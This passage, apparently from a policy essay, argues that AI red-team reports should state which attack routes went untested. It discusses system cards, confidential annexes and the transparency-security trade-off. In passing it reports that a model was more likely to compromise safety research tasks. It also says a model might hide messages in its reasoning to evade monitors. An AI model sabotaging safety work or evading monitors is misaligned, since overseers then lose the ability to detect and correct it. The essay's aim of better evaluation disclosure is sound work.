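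A company could defeat the purpose of the template by listing many exclusions in small print to protect itself from blame. To prevent this, the report should rank exclusions by how much each one widens the range, and mention the largest alongside the headline result. A journalist can quote "Attacks succeeded 5% of the time by the routes we tested, which we estimate are 70% of the threat" as easily as the 5% figure alone.

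### What three recent documents disclose

Three published documents already contain parts of the template. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its jailbreak tests target the model without the product's safeguards, and so measure only one layer of protection. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers the risks from a misaligned model, including how well Anthropic monitors it. The study by Feffer and colleagues examines how instructions affect automated red teams.

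| Document | What the tests left out | A stated limit on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | The product's other safeguards, in the jailbreak tests | Seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings |
| Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview | All but one key component of the monitoring system, in the red-team attacks on it | Some statements about risk cover only failures similar to those already found in this model |
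| Feffer and colleagues | Closed models whose makers did not reply, and open models whose licences ruled out testing | Adding one frontier model greatly changed a main comparison |

Only the third row of the table involves a lack of permission. The two company disclosures give useful information about technical coverage. But a reader who knows that testers attacked one layer of a product still does not know whether they were allowed to deceive staff or approach suppliers, so evaluators need to state those permissions separately.

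Both companies added these cautions after publication. Anthropic clarified the scope of its red teaming three days later, and OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations after six days, adding the warning about unobserved failures. They deserve credit for dating the changes openly, but many readers will have seen only the first version. Evaluators could avoid this simply by writing the last entry of the template before release.

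Where a disclosure appears also matters. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card included AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula thinks the card gave this finding little prominence and put it under a reassuring headline. Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that the OpenAI and Google cards had similar limitations.

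The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* complains that Anthropic's tests for some of the most serious capabilities have become "largely vibe checks" because models keep getting top marks on the formal tests. If that is right, the entry on remaining uncertainty becomes more important, since a subjective judgement doesn't come with an error margin.

Another LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects to claims that the model cannot do certain things, such as hide messages in its written reasoning. The overview of OpenAI's card says the company has seen no evidence of such messages, and takes this as a sign that the model can mostly evade monitors only on tasks that need less reasoning. If OpenAI's methods could not have recognised a well-hidden message, finding none is as uninformative as finding no corrupt staff in a test that forbade bribery.

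### Would the list help attackers?

Companies may worry that a public list of untested routes would show criminals where to look. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the transparency–security trade-off, in which openness allows accountability but can also help people who want to do harm.

The worry that reporting untested areas will help attackers is weak for broad threat classes. Criminals already know about bribery, and Anthropic's public bounty rules already say that it does not normally reward findings that involve insiders or phishing. Capable attackers also do their own research. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites CrowdStrike's finding that, of the software flaws attackers exploited, they had weaponised 42% before public disclosure.

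However, publishing details can be dangerous. A criminal would learn very little from "Testers could not attack suppliers." But a criminal who read "The calendar plug-in's maker refused a test, and nobody monitors what the plug-in sends" would learn which company to attack and that nobody is likely to notice. A company could publish the threat class, the reason for the ban and its effect on the range, while withholding names, software versions and gaps in monitoring.

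*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* suggests putting the withheld details in a confidential annex for a regulator, an auditor or a large customer to read. The company can also publish a hash of the annex, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the text. If an incident happens later, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that the company had recorded the blind spot beforehand.

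Companies can also use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold findings. At the 2024 workshop behind Carnegie Mellon University's paper, the computer scientist Hoda Heidari presented a review of six red-teaming exercises by technology companies and said that some findings had been deemed "too sensitive" to publish. Outsiders cannot tell whether such findings would help attackers or merely embarrass the company. The public report should therefore include the number of items in the annex, their threat classes, and who outside the company has read the annex.

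Companies can publish more than they do without revealing much sensitive information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they publish their risk models with dangerous details removed. OpenAI's framework scored 25% on this item because it mentions threat models but does not publish their details. Some details also stop being sensitive. For example, once the plug-in maker has agreed to a test and fixed what the testers found, the company can publish that part of the annex so that outsiders can judge whether the original summary was fair.
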